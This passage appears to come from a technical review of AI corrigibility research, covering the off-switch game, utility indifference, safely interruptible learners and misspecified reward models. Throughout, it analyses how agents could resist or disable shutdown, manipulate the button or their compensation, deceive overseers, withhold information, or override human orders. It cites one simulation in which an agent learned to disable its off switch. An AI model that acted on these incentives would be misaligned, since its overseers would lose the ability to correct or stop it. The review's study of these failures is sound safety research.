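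Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the noisy human. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers. Three describe the action: the probability that it is good, its average benefit if it is good, and its average harm if it is bad. The other two are the human's chances of deciding correctly in each case. The expected utility of waiting is

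P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × average benefit − P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × average harm.

Waiting therefore beats acting when the harm she would rightly stop is greater than the benefit she would wrongly stop. In the example, 5 times the share of bad actions she catches must exceed 9 times the share of good actions she blocks.

The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they caught the same share of the robot's bad actions, that would be worth 0.68, so by this test the robot should wait for them as long as they block fewer than about 7.6% of its good actions. Even a very careless approver can be worth consulting if asking carries no penalty and the approver rarely blocks a good action.

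### When asking has a cost

Asking usually involves some loss, if only of the human's attention. In the example with a perfect human, the robot gains 5 by waiting, so it asks as long as it loses less than that by asking. If the bad outcome has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the gain is only 0.5, and a robot that loses 0.6 per question acts without asking. Over a thousand such actions, it would cause about ten of the bad outcomes and lose 500. It would have lost 600 by asking every time, so by its own estimates the robot is right not to ask.

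In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) study this case and other changes to the game. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of games, including this one, in which a robot serves a human and only the human knows her utility function. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would probably never do anything its owner objects to, but it would be practically useless, so the best robot for such an owner skips some questions.

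Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose that one action is worth −1, another is worth +1, and the robot proposes the first at the start of a 100-round game. The human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which it might find a better one, so it skips its turn and stays on. This problem arises because the human can reject a bad action only by ending the game. When they add a third reply, "wait", an order to switch off means that no remaining action is worth trying, and the robot has no reason to disobey it.

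A second difficulty in long games is that the robot may propose a plan with many steps, which is harder for a person to judge than a single action. She is then more likely to make mistakes, which gives the robot more reason to ignore her. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each question easier but requires more of them, which brings back the burden of asking.

Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their robots fail. A robot that disobeys an order to switch off typically pauses or seeks more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. But this offers no protection when the robot decides an action isn't worth asking about, because the human then has no chance to reject it.

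A delay can also be harmful because of what others do in the meantime. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several operate side by side. If each of two agents believes the other may act without consulting anyone, waiting becomes risky for both, and they may both go ahead even if each would have deferred on its own. In the worked example, this can happen if a rival gains more than 5 from the delay.

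### Where the robot's doubt comes from

The robot in the original game starts with the right amount of doubt. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it learns from the human instead. She first sends a message made up of her choices between pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot fits a *Gaussian process* to these choices, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible utility functions and a probability for each. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers to the human.

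Their results match the original ones. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a human who never errs, and a robot with no uncertainty never does best to defer to a fallible human. If the robot is uncertain and the human is fallible, the best choice depends on how uncertain and how fallible they are. They find Wängberg and colleagues' model of a fallible human artificial because she sometimes pursues the opposite of what she wants. The human in their own model has trouble telling similar options apart.

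Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that kept a spread of estimates did defer, and the choice among three methods of calculating the spread made little difference. They conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty, including ordinary neural networks.

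In these models, the robot needs such a measure, and the measure has to be roughly right. The coding model that badly overrated its own patches had an estimate of its own uncertainty, but the estimate was inaccurate. The simulated robots started with accurate assumptions about the kind of utility function they might meet, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. Later sections cover robots whose assumptions are wrong or whose uncertainty shrinks as they learn, and cases where the robot also knows things the human doesn't.

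If communicating carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfect human. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want a working off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating. But people who are busy or asleep impose that penalty whether they intend to or not.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the signalling approach by adding a shutdown command to the human's message, so she no longer has to wait for the robot to offer her a veto. But the robot still receives the command as information about her preferences and chooses what to do with it.

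### Making the agent indifferent to the button

An agent may need to be stopped even when it is confident. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for a utility function that makes an agent obey a shutdown button without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the button press. In their model, the agent takes one action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The agent has a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, which rewards it for shutting down.

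The obvious design uses the normal utility function unless somebody presses the shutdown button, and the shutdown utility function if somebody does. This fails unless the two functions are balanced exactly. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 4 from carrying on with its task. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent loses 4 when the programmers press the button, so it has a reason to disable the button or deceive them. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get them to press the button, and the easiest way may be to do something alarming.

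*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It covers agents that can influence the shutdown button and care only about outcomes, not about whether they have tampered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

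*Utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues adapt, removes the preference. When the programmers press the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a compensation f:

f = (normal utility it expects if nobody presses) − (shutdown utility it expects if somebody presses).

In the example, f is 4 − 0 = 4, so the agent expects 4 either way. The compensation has to change with what the agent expects from carrying on. If the agent learns that its task will certainly succeed, it expects 10 from carrying on, and a compensation of 4 would leave it with a reason to resist. The calculation therefore uses what the agent expects given everything it has done and seen.

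Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. Both results hold even if the agent is certain that its task is going well. This is the main advantage over the off-switch game, where a confident robot has no reason to let a fallible human decide.

The same proof exposes a serious weakness. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would lower its utility by 0.01 through lost work. The shutdown function assigns a loss of 1,000 to machines that won't stop, but the compensation rises by 1,000 to cancel it. The agent therefore avoids the 0.01 loss by building machines that nobody can stop. It is indifferent to the switch, so it won't give up any utility to keep the switch useful.

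The agent also has an incentive to manipulate its compensation, which depends on what it expects if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is 10 and the agent expects 10 either way. In the worked example, an agent could raise its expected utility from 4 to 10 by arranging a press whenever the action turns out to lose 50. People would still suffer the damage, but the agent would be compensated as if the action had gone well.

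Jessica Taylor proposed a variant called *causal indifference* that fixes both problems. The agent imagines one case in which an outside force leaves the button alone and another in which that force presses it. The agent can't influence which case occurs, so it chooses a plan that does well in both. Unstoppable machines do badly when the button is pressed, so the agent now has a reason to give up 0.01 to prevent them. The arm no longer helps, because an unpressed button is no longer evidence that the coin landed heads.

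Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that neither version gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. For example, an indifferent agent that has noticed links to live files in the test folder gains nothing by hiding them or by mentioning them to a developer who might then stop it.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Many agents have no written utility function for shutdown and instead learn from rewards, which change when they are interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half of the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns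 to stay indoors, which its operators did not intend.

An agent may also learn to disable the button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent in a simple simulated grid whose operator interrupted it during training. By trial and error, the agent learned that it could get more reward by going out of its way to disable the button and then returning to collect reward. It ended with 9,945 of a possible 9,967 points, having lost 22 by disabling the button.

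Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another one, which might make the agent stop or back away from a cliff. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up behaving as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. A single term in the learning rule can determine whether a learner meets this definition.

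*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the best action available next. It uses the best action even if an operator forces a different one, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. *Sarsa*, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next, so an interruption lowers its estimates for the actions that led up to it.

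Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two situations. In the first, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second, where it gets 1 if nobody interrupts it and 0 if somebody does. Each reward counts for half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half of the agent's visits to the second situation, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first situation, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. A modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, behaves like Q-learning because it updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy, regardless of what the operator made it do.

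*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions and to more kinds of learner.

| Learner | How it judges an action | What it learns from interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes the best action will follow | To ignore them |
| Safe Sarsa | Assumes an action from its own policy will follow | To ignore them |
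| Ordinary Sarsa | Uses the action that did follow | To avoid situations that lead to them, for example by disabling the switch |
| Evolution strategies | Compare whole policies by total reward | To avoid them in any way that pays, including looking harmless to the overseer |

Earlier experimenters suspected that "off-policy" algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interruptions, and that "on-policy" algorithms such as Sarsa do not. Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores them, so a developer can't use the label to predict how interruptions will affect an agent. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains the difference by which causal effects an algorithm takes into account. Q-learning leaves out the operator's effect on the agent's actions, while evolution strategies include all effects.

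A learner that ignores every change to its chosen actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself. As Langlois and Everitt note, a robot that learns this way won't learn to avoid damaging its own arm.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can be made safely interruptible. This gap is important today because most of the reinforcement learning that companies apply to language models uses these methods.

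The proofs also hold only for certain kinds of world and button. The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out the traps discussed in the previous section. But operators most need a stop button when the damage would be permanent. Orseau and Armstrong prove a version of the result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of worlds, but they measure the agent's performance from whatever situation it has reached, which is the kind of measure Plaut and colleagues criticised.

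An operator who interrupted the agent every time could keep it from ever learning about some situations. In the proofs, the agent therefore disregards an interruption with a probability that shrinks over time. For the idealised agent, this probability is 1/log(t + 1) at step t, or about 7% after a million steps. The agent makes a new random choice at every step, so if it ignores one interruption, a second usually works.

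Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has written a correct reward function, so an interruption carries no information about what the agent should want. In the off-switch game, a veto is valuable because it does carry that information. If a developer stops a safely interruptible agent from deleting live files, the agent learns nothing from the stop itself and may try again as soon as it regains control.

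The agent doesn't plan around interruptions. Suppose a robot's operators shut it down at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally it would finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong, who mention this case, suspect that scheduled shutdowns may need a completely different solution.

### A working switch and an informed human

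Carey and Everitt work backwards from the result that people want. They prove that an agent leaves the human at least as well off, on average, as some neutral level if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent, along with any other agents it has created, shuts down whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it.
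- *Caution*: stopping the agent never leaves the human below the neutral level on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Indifference mainly concerns the first condition. To satisfy the second, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent happens to leave the human vigilant. This assumption could fail in their running example, where a chatbot rewarded for time spent in conversation might obey any request to stop but steer the conversation so that the user never makes one.

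The condition is strict because vigilance must hold with probability 1. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the plausible defects even though they were looking for errors. An agent could help by explaining the consequences of its plans, and Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate them. Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that enforces all three conditions directly, but its designer would need to know the human's utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who knew this function could build an agent to maximise it instead.

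Another approach gives the agent separate reasons to do the things that indifference leaves out. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five goals: deference to the human, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and the task itself. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that the resulting agent defers in the off-switch game and extends the guarantees to games with many steps and incomplete information. Such an agent would give up success on its task to keep its switch working, and it would have a reason not to mislead the person holding the switch.

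Much then depends on how well the designer has defined the goals. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for deception because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for ways to do so that the definition didn't cover. Putting truthfulness above the task removes much of that reason, but it doesn't fix a poor definition of truthfulness.

### Comparing the three kinds of proof

An agent with a mentor has to recognize when to ask for help, whereas an interruptible learner relies entirely on the human to notice mistakes. The proofs about interruption take the human's button press as given and do not model how the person decides to press it. The off-switch game relies on both the robot being uncertain about its action and the human judging that action correctly.

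| | Mentor query | Off-switch game | Interruptible learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The agent, by asking | The robot, by waiting for a decision | The human, by interrupting |
| What the agent must believe | That the mentor may do better, or that the situation is unfamiliar | That the action may be bad for the human, and that she is likely to know | Nothing about its own mistakes |
| What the human must know | A safe action in the current situation | Whether the proposed action is better than switching off | That something is going wrong, without a prompt and in time to stop it |

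## Confident errors when the truth is missing from the agent's model

The proofs about mentors assume the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers, and the off-switch game assumes the robot starts with the right amount of doubt. If these assumptions fail, an agent can be confident about a harmful action and see no reason to ask for help. A person may still interrupt it, but only if they recognise a danger the agent has missed.

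### Unknown to whom

A danger can be an unknown unknown to the designer, the agent or the person watching, even when the others know about it. What can still prevent the harm depends on who is unaware of the danger.

| Who has never considered the danger | In the deletion example | What can still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | Nobody who built the agent thought about folder links, but the agent can work out that they might exist | The agent's own caution, a help request or an interruption |
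| The agent | The agent treats every entry as an ordinary file or subfolder | An interruption |
| The human | The developer has never heard of folder links | The agent's own caution, or a help request that explains the danger |

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem for the pessimistic agent covers dangers the designer doesn't know about, because the agent's class of world-models is broad enough to include worlds in which those dangers end all reward. The theorem also covers catastrophes that people wouldn't recognise at the time, as long as the mentor doesn't cause them.

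Pessimism doesn't protect against a danger that the agent's model leaves out. If the agent initially gives almost no probability to the world in which the event ends all reward, the theorem's lower bound on safety falls below zero and guarantees nothing. An agent that is 100% sure that the entries in the test folder are ordinary subfolders considers no other possibility, so it never asks for help, however pessimistic it is.

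The agent can be careful about a danger without having the right explanation for it. It might consider a world in which deleting entries that take up no disk space ends all reward, without knowing why, and that could be enough to make it careful with links. But if the true world is missing from the class of models the agent considers, the proof no longer ensures that such a model keeps enough probability to affect what the agent does.

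Cohen and Hutter point out that a smaller class would also work, provided that each model in it comes with copies in which reward stops after the events in question. But a designer who adds these copies by hand has to know which events to include, and any danger the designer overlooks will also be missing from the agent's models.

They also give an informal example in which pessimism helps because the agent's models include the right one. An operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. One world-model equates the reward with the number typed, and another equates it with how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent that considers both models plausible leaves the keyboard alone, because seizing it would presumably earn little if the reward depends on satisfaction. Without the satisfaction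 model, the agent would lose this reason for restraint.

### When the robot underestimates the danger

In the off-switch game, the robot can make a confident error even if it hasn't ruled out the bad outcome. Suppose again that an action is worth +10 if it goes well and −50 if it goes badly. The true probability of the bad outcome is 0.1, but the robot estimates it at 0.001. The human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, and the robot knows this.

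| | Expected utility by the robot's estimate | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.94 | 4.00 |
| Wait for the human | 9.89 | 8.86 |

The robot acts because it estimates that the human's rare mistaken vetoes would lose more than her correct ones would save. By acting, it actually gives up 4.86 per decision. It expects one bad outcome in a thousand such actions, but about a hundred occur.

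With an accurate estimate, the robot would wait for a human who errs up to about 36% of the time, but with this one it waits only if she errs less than about 0.5% of the time. Its mistaken estimate therefore leads it to ignore a very reliable person, and it would describe the decision as a reasonable response to her fallibility.

The robot would wait for this human if it put the probability of the bad outcome above about 0.2%. A warning sign just over twice as likely before a bad outcome as before a good one would therefore change its decision. If the robot instead starts by giving the bad outcome zero probability, no warning sign can change its decision.

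Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident in its utility estimates will be hard to correct, and they leave misspecification to later work.

### Robots that lack a feature

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The human's utility is a weighted sum of an action's *features*, such as how long it takes or how much it costs. The robot can see the features but has to infer the weights from the human's orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

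If the robot's model is right, disobedience can be useful. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. It has an advantage whenever the human isn't perfectly rational, because it can correct her mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

They then simulated robots whose models had the wrong features, in a world with ten actions and ten features that mattered. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models obeyed more than robots with the correct set, and still reached the full advantage over blind obedience. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed every order.

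A robot disobeys some sensible orders when its model lacks the feature that explains them. Suppose it can clear the test folder in one minute, in three minutes with a check for links, or in ten minutes by a method with no added benefit, and its model includes only time. The developer orders the three-minute method to protect the live files. The one-minute method would be best if she wanted speed, and the ten-minute method would be best if she wanted delay, so no preference about time makes three minutes the best choice. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and picks another method.

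Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. This is good advice when designers are deciding how many features to include from a list of those that might matter, but it helps less with a feature that nobody has thought of.

They also offer a test that doesn't require anyone to name the missing feature. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations, during a *burn-in* period. For each order, it works out what it would have done after hearing that order alone, using maximum likelihood, which picks the weights under which the order was most probable. A robot with adequate features should nearly always agree with the order. If the robot disagrees too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

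Another advantage of maximum likelihood here is that a robot using it takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. This isn't true of the robot that would be best under a perfect model, and Milli and colleagues know of no similarly simple test for that robot.

In the folder example, the order to spend three minutes would alert the robot without giving it any information about links. But the burn-in has to include such an order. If the first ten folders contain no links, the developer may order the fastest method each time, and the robot will pass the test. In the reported deletion case, the developer's ten earlier jobs had also gone well.

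### A robot with a sign error

A robot can also be very uncertain, but about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one whose value depends on which of two equally likely types of human it serves. Only the human knows her type. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns a loss into a gain.

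| Type of human | True value of the risky action | Value calculated by the faulty robot | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates the risky action | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmed by the risky action | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot is uncertain which type of human it serves and updates its estimate from her orders. But learning her type would not change its choice, because it rates the risky action above the safe one for both types. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the human is the type who loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

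Giving the human a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot carries on because it expects a gain of 54. The theorems about the off-switch game don't apply to it, because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given what it has seen. More evidence won't fix its beliefs, since the error is in the formula it uses to turn evidence into a decision.

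Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This safeguard fails if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the place where the button works, because the faulty robot takes that route and again causes the loss of 50.

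Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down, and the human gains nothing from having the robot. With a simple version of utility indifference, the result depends on trivial details. The robot leaves the button alone if avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, but if it can reuse the button's parts for a small benefit, it avoids the button and the human loses 50 again.

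Carey also shows how an agent can pass the burn-in test with a broken model. Suppose the developer always removes links safely, leaving the files they point to untouched. The agent records both this and deleting the files through the links as "remove the entry". It predicts the developer's actions perfectly during the burn-in, but afterwards it deletes the files through the links every time. If it confuses shutting down with another action in the same way, it could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

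*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that misspecification is a problem but replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The reply is fair, since any shutdown mechanism needs some part of the system to work. But people need a stop button most when something else has already gone wrong, so the button should depend on as little of the rest of the system as possible.

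Carey would like an agent's obedience to a shutdown command to depend on one small module whose code people can verify, instead of on a flawless reward function and set of beliefs. Even if much of the system's model is wrong, the module would have to be able to override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one. The module would also do nothing until somebody recognised a problem and gave the command.

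### When the robot has learned enough

Milli and colleagues' robot obeys less as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute generalizes this tendency into an objection, known as *fully updated deference*, to any deference that depends on the agent's uncertainty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and relays a short debate about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

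We can illustrate the objection with invented numbers. A robot thinks that people want one of two things, with equal probability, and scores each outcome as a share of the best possible result:

- If it guesses which one they want, it expects 0.5.
- If it lets people switch it off and do the job themselves, it expects 0.6, because they know what they want but do the job less well.
- If it refuses to switch off, finds out what they want and then does the job perfectly, it expects 1, minus perhaps 0.05 for the effort of finding out.

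Given only the first two options, the robot prefers to be switched off. If it can also learn first and act later, it prefers to resist being switched off. The off-switch game omits this option because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

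Yudkowsky adds that the robot stops investigating, even if it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubt. It then does whatever is best on average across the remaining possibilities. A robot that can foresee this point has a reason to protect itself from shutdown long before it gets there.

Russell replies that a robot can become certain of something terrible only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise it would gradually learn what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. If it wasn't sure that continuing to observe was harmless, it would ask about that too. Russell also thinks a small error would be tolerable, because a robot whose goal still gave people 99.9% of the achievable benefit would probably serve them much better than they could serve themselves.

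Russell is right about robots whose confidence is warranted. If a robot really has learned what people want, a mistaken veto only does harm, and ignoring it is no worse than a self-driving car ignoring a toddler who presses the off switch.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write a learning rule that ends up close enough to human values. If the designers leave out a line of code, the finished robot won't let them add it later. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the disagreement is about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

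The examples in this section suggest that it could. Carey's robot has a single sign wrong in its formula and mistakes a loss of 50 for a gain of 54, so a small error in the formula can mean a large loss for people. Even if the robot's model includes the true preferences, the evidence might never single them out. An agent that has watched a developer clear a hundred ordinary folders can't tell whether she wants every entry deleted or only the entries that aren't links. If it sees no way to find out and considers the first much more likely, it will delete the links' targets too.

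Whether the robot's confidence is warranted is also hard to tell. The robot can't always tell, because a robot that confuses two actions may predict every order as accurately as one with the right model. Milli and colleagues' test detects only bad models that fail to explain the orders given during the burn-in. People may notice that the robot is doing something they don't want, but by then a confident robot may not let them stop it. A stop switch that works only while the robot has doubts is therefore a poor safeguard against confident errors.

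A confident robot may also have a reason to weaken human oversight. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. For these agents, a person's power to overrule them only makes success less likely. Even a goal of human welfare doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent can make a veto less likely without harming anyone, for instance by influencing the people who hold it. In the example with the underestimated danger, the robot thinks it loses about 0.05 by leaving the decision to the human, so it would accept any way of keeping the decision from her that loses less. Clark concedes that people dispute how many real agents are like this, and that having an incentive doesn't mean an agent will act on it.

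One way to protect the switch is to rank deference above the task, as Nayebi's design does. Nayebi keeps the two separate because no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a class that includes opportunities to switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. An agent that ranks deference first can accept a shutdown without doubting its task, but it still needs a good enough model of the switch. If it doesn't know which cable powers the switch, it could cut that cable with complete confidence.

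### Dangers that people would not recognise

Cohen and Hutter warn that a person with a stop button may not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions that she would never have started herself. Human interruption therefore may not be enough when the agent can't be relied on to doubt itself.

A developer can use a few familiar commands safely for years without learning what they would do in an unusual order. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular commands in a row, and twenty ordinary commands are available at each step. Someone choosing at random would produce that sequence about once in 10 trillion attempts, but an agent that searches for sequences with a high expected reward may find it on the first day. The developer watching the agent would see ten ordinary commands, so she may be a poor supervisor even if she is an excellent mentor.

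Cohen and Hutter also expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people because people very often overlook patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence. If so, the agent's most useful plans will tend to rely on facts its supervisor hasn't noticed, which would make it hard for her to tell a brilliant plan from a disastrous one.

She could stop anything she doesn't understand. This would prevent the ten-command disaster if she noticed the sequence was unusual, but it would also stop most of the plans that make the agent useful. If one unfamiliar plan in a thousand is harmful, she blocks 999 good plans for each bad one. This policy makes sense if the bad plan would be catastrophic, but few people would keep it up for long in ordinary work.

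### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose an agent is about to make 100 harmful errors. It doubts 80 of them, asks for help, and gets a good answer each time. The other 20 are confident errors, which only an interruption can prevent. If the person watching catches half of these, 10 get through. If she catches only a fifth, because the errors that look normal to the agent also look normal to her, 16 get through.

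She may be equally good at spotting errors overall in both cases. Suppose she would notice 50 of the 100 errors by watching an agent that never asks for help. The harm then depends on which 50 she notices.

| Overlap between the two blind spots | Errors she would notice among the 80 the agent doubts | Errors she notices among the 20 it is confident about | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
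| None | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| No more than chance | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| Complete | 50 | 0 | 20 |

In every row, the agent catches 80% of the errors and the person catches 50%, but the number that get through ranges from 0 to 20. The overlap between the errors they miss therefore matters as much as either catch rate.

It also determines which improvements are worth making. In the row with strong overlap, training might raise the number of errors the person would notice from 50 to 70. If the agent already doubts all of the additional 20, 16 errors still get through. If she instead learns to notice six more of the agent's confident errors, her total rises only to 56, but only 10 get through.

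The agent and the person will probably miss many of the same errors if they rely on the same cues, such as the plausible appearance and passed checks that misled programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. A separate tool that lists every link in a folder before a deletion could reduce this overlap by showing the developer something that neither she nor the agent had looked for.

To measure how much protection interruptions add, designers should test people on errors that the agent has rated as safe. If the test covered all kinds of errors, the person in the strong-overlap row would score 50%, although she stops only 20% of the errors that nobody else will catch.

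## Models in which agent and human both decide and know different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth and the robot has to guess. In practice, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. A developer knows which of her folders matter, while her agent may have read code that she has never opened. In two of the models in this section, both sides have private knowledge. A third model covers how they coordinate when both see the same situation. In all three, the human can stop an action only if the agent first asks.

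### A game about deleting files

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original game's three moves: act, switch off or wait. The agent and the human still want the same thing, and the human reasons perfectly, but each now sees only part of the situation.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on just one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

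| | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

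The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human follows the same rule as before, and the average result rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest any pair of policies can achieve.

Asking the human about legacy code does harm here because she would stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. The agent knows that legacy code fails half the time, so going ahead without asking isn't a confident error.

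If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly every time. The agent could then always wait, and the average result would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Waiting does badly in the original example only because the agent can't tell her this.

### When more knowledge means less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make every decision if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows, even if neither side knows everything. The agent can always wait without loss if the human is the better-informed side in this sense, and it never needs to wait if it is the better-informed side itself.

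The agent can wait less often as the human learns more. A second version of the game has three operating systems and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When she sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the agent always waits, she allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, and the average result is 1. If she sees the full version number and the agent still always waits, the average rises to 7/6. It rises further, to 4/3, if the agent runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. She then knows that every request concerns code B, so she can stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two.

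Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an agent offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits when there are few or some, and the average result is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, and the average falls to 5/3.

Even letting the agent send messages can make it wait less often. If it has too few messages to describe every situation, it may do best to use them where the human's judgment matters most and handle the rest alone. If it can describe everything it sees, it can go back to always waiting.

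Given these results, the number of requests is a poor measure of how well oversight is working. When the human learned the full version number, requests fell and outcomes improved. If both sides make the best use of what they know, extra information cannot make the outcome worse.

This guarantee fails if the human infers nothing from being asked. Garber and colleagues give an example in which giving such a human more information about the situation lowers the average result from 1/2 to 1/3. With less information, she approves a group of cases that looks good on average, and the agent turns itself off when it knows the action would be bad. With more information, she rejects some of these cases because they look bad on average, even though the agent would have asked only about the good ones. An agent serving her could therefore have a reason to withhold information from her.

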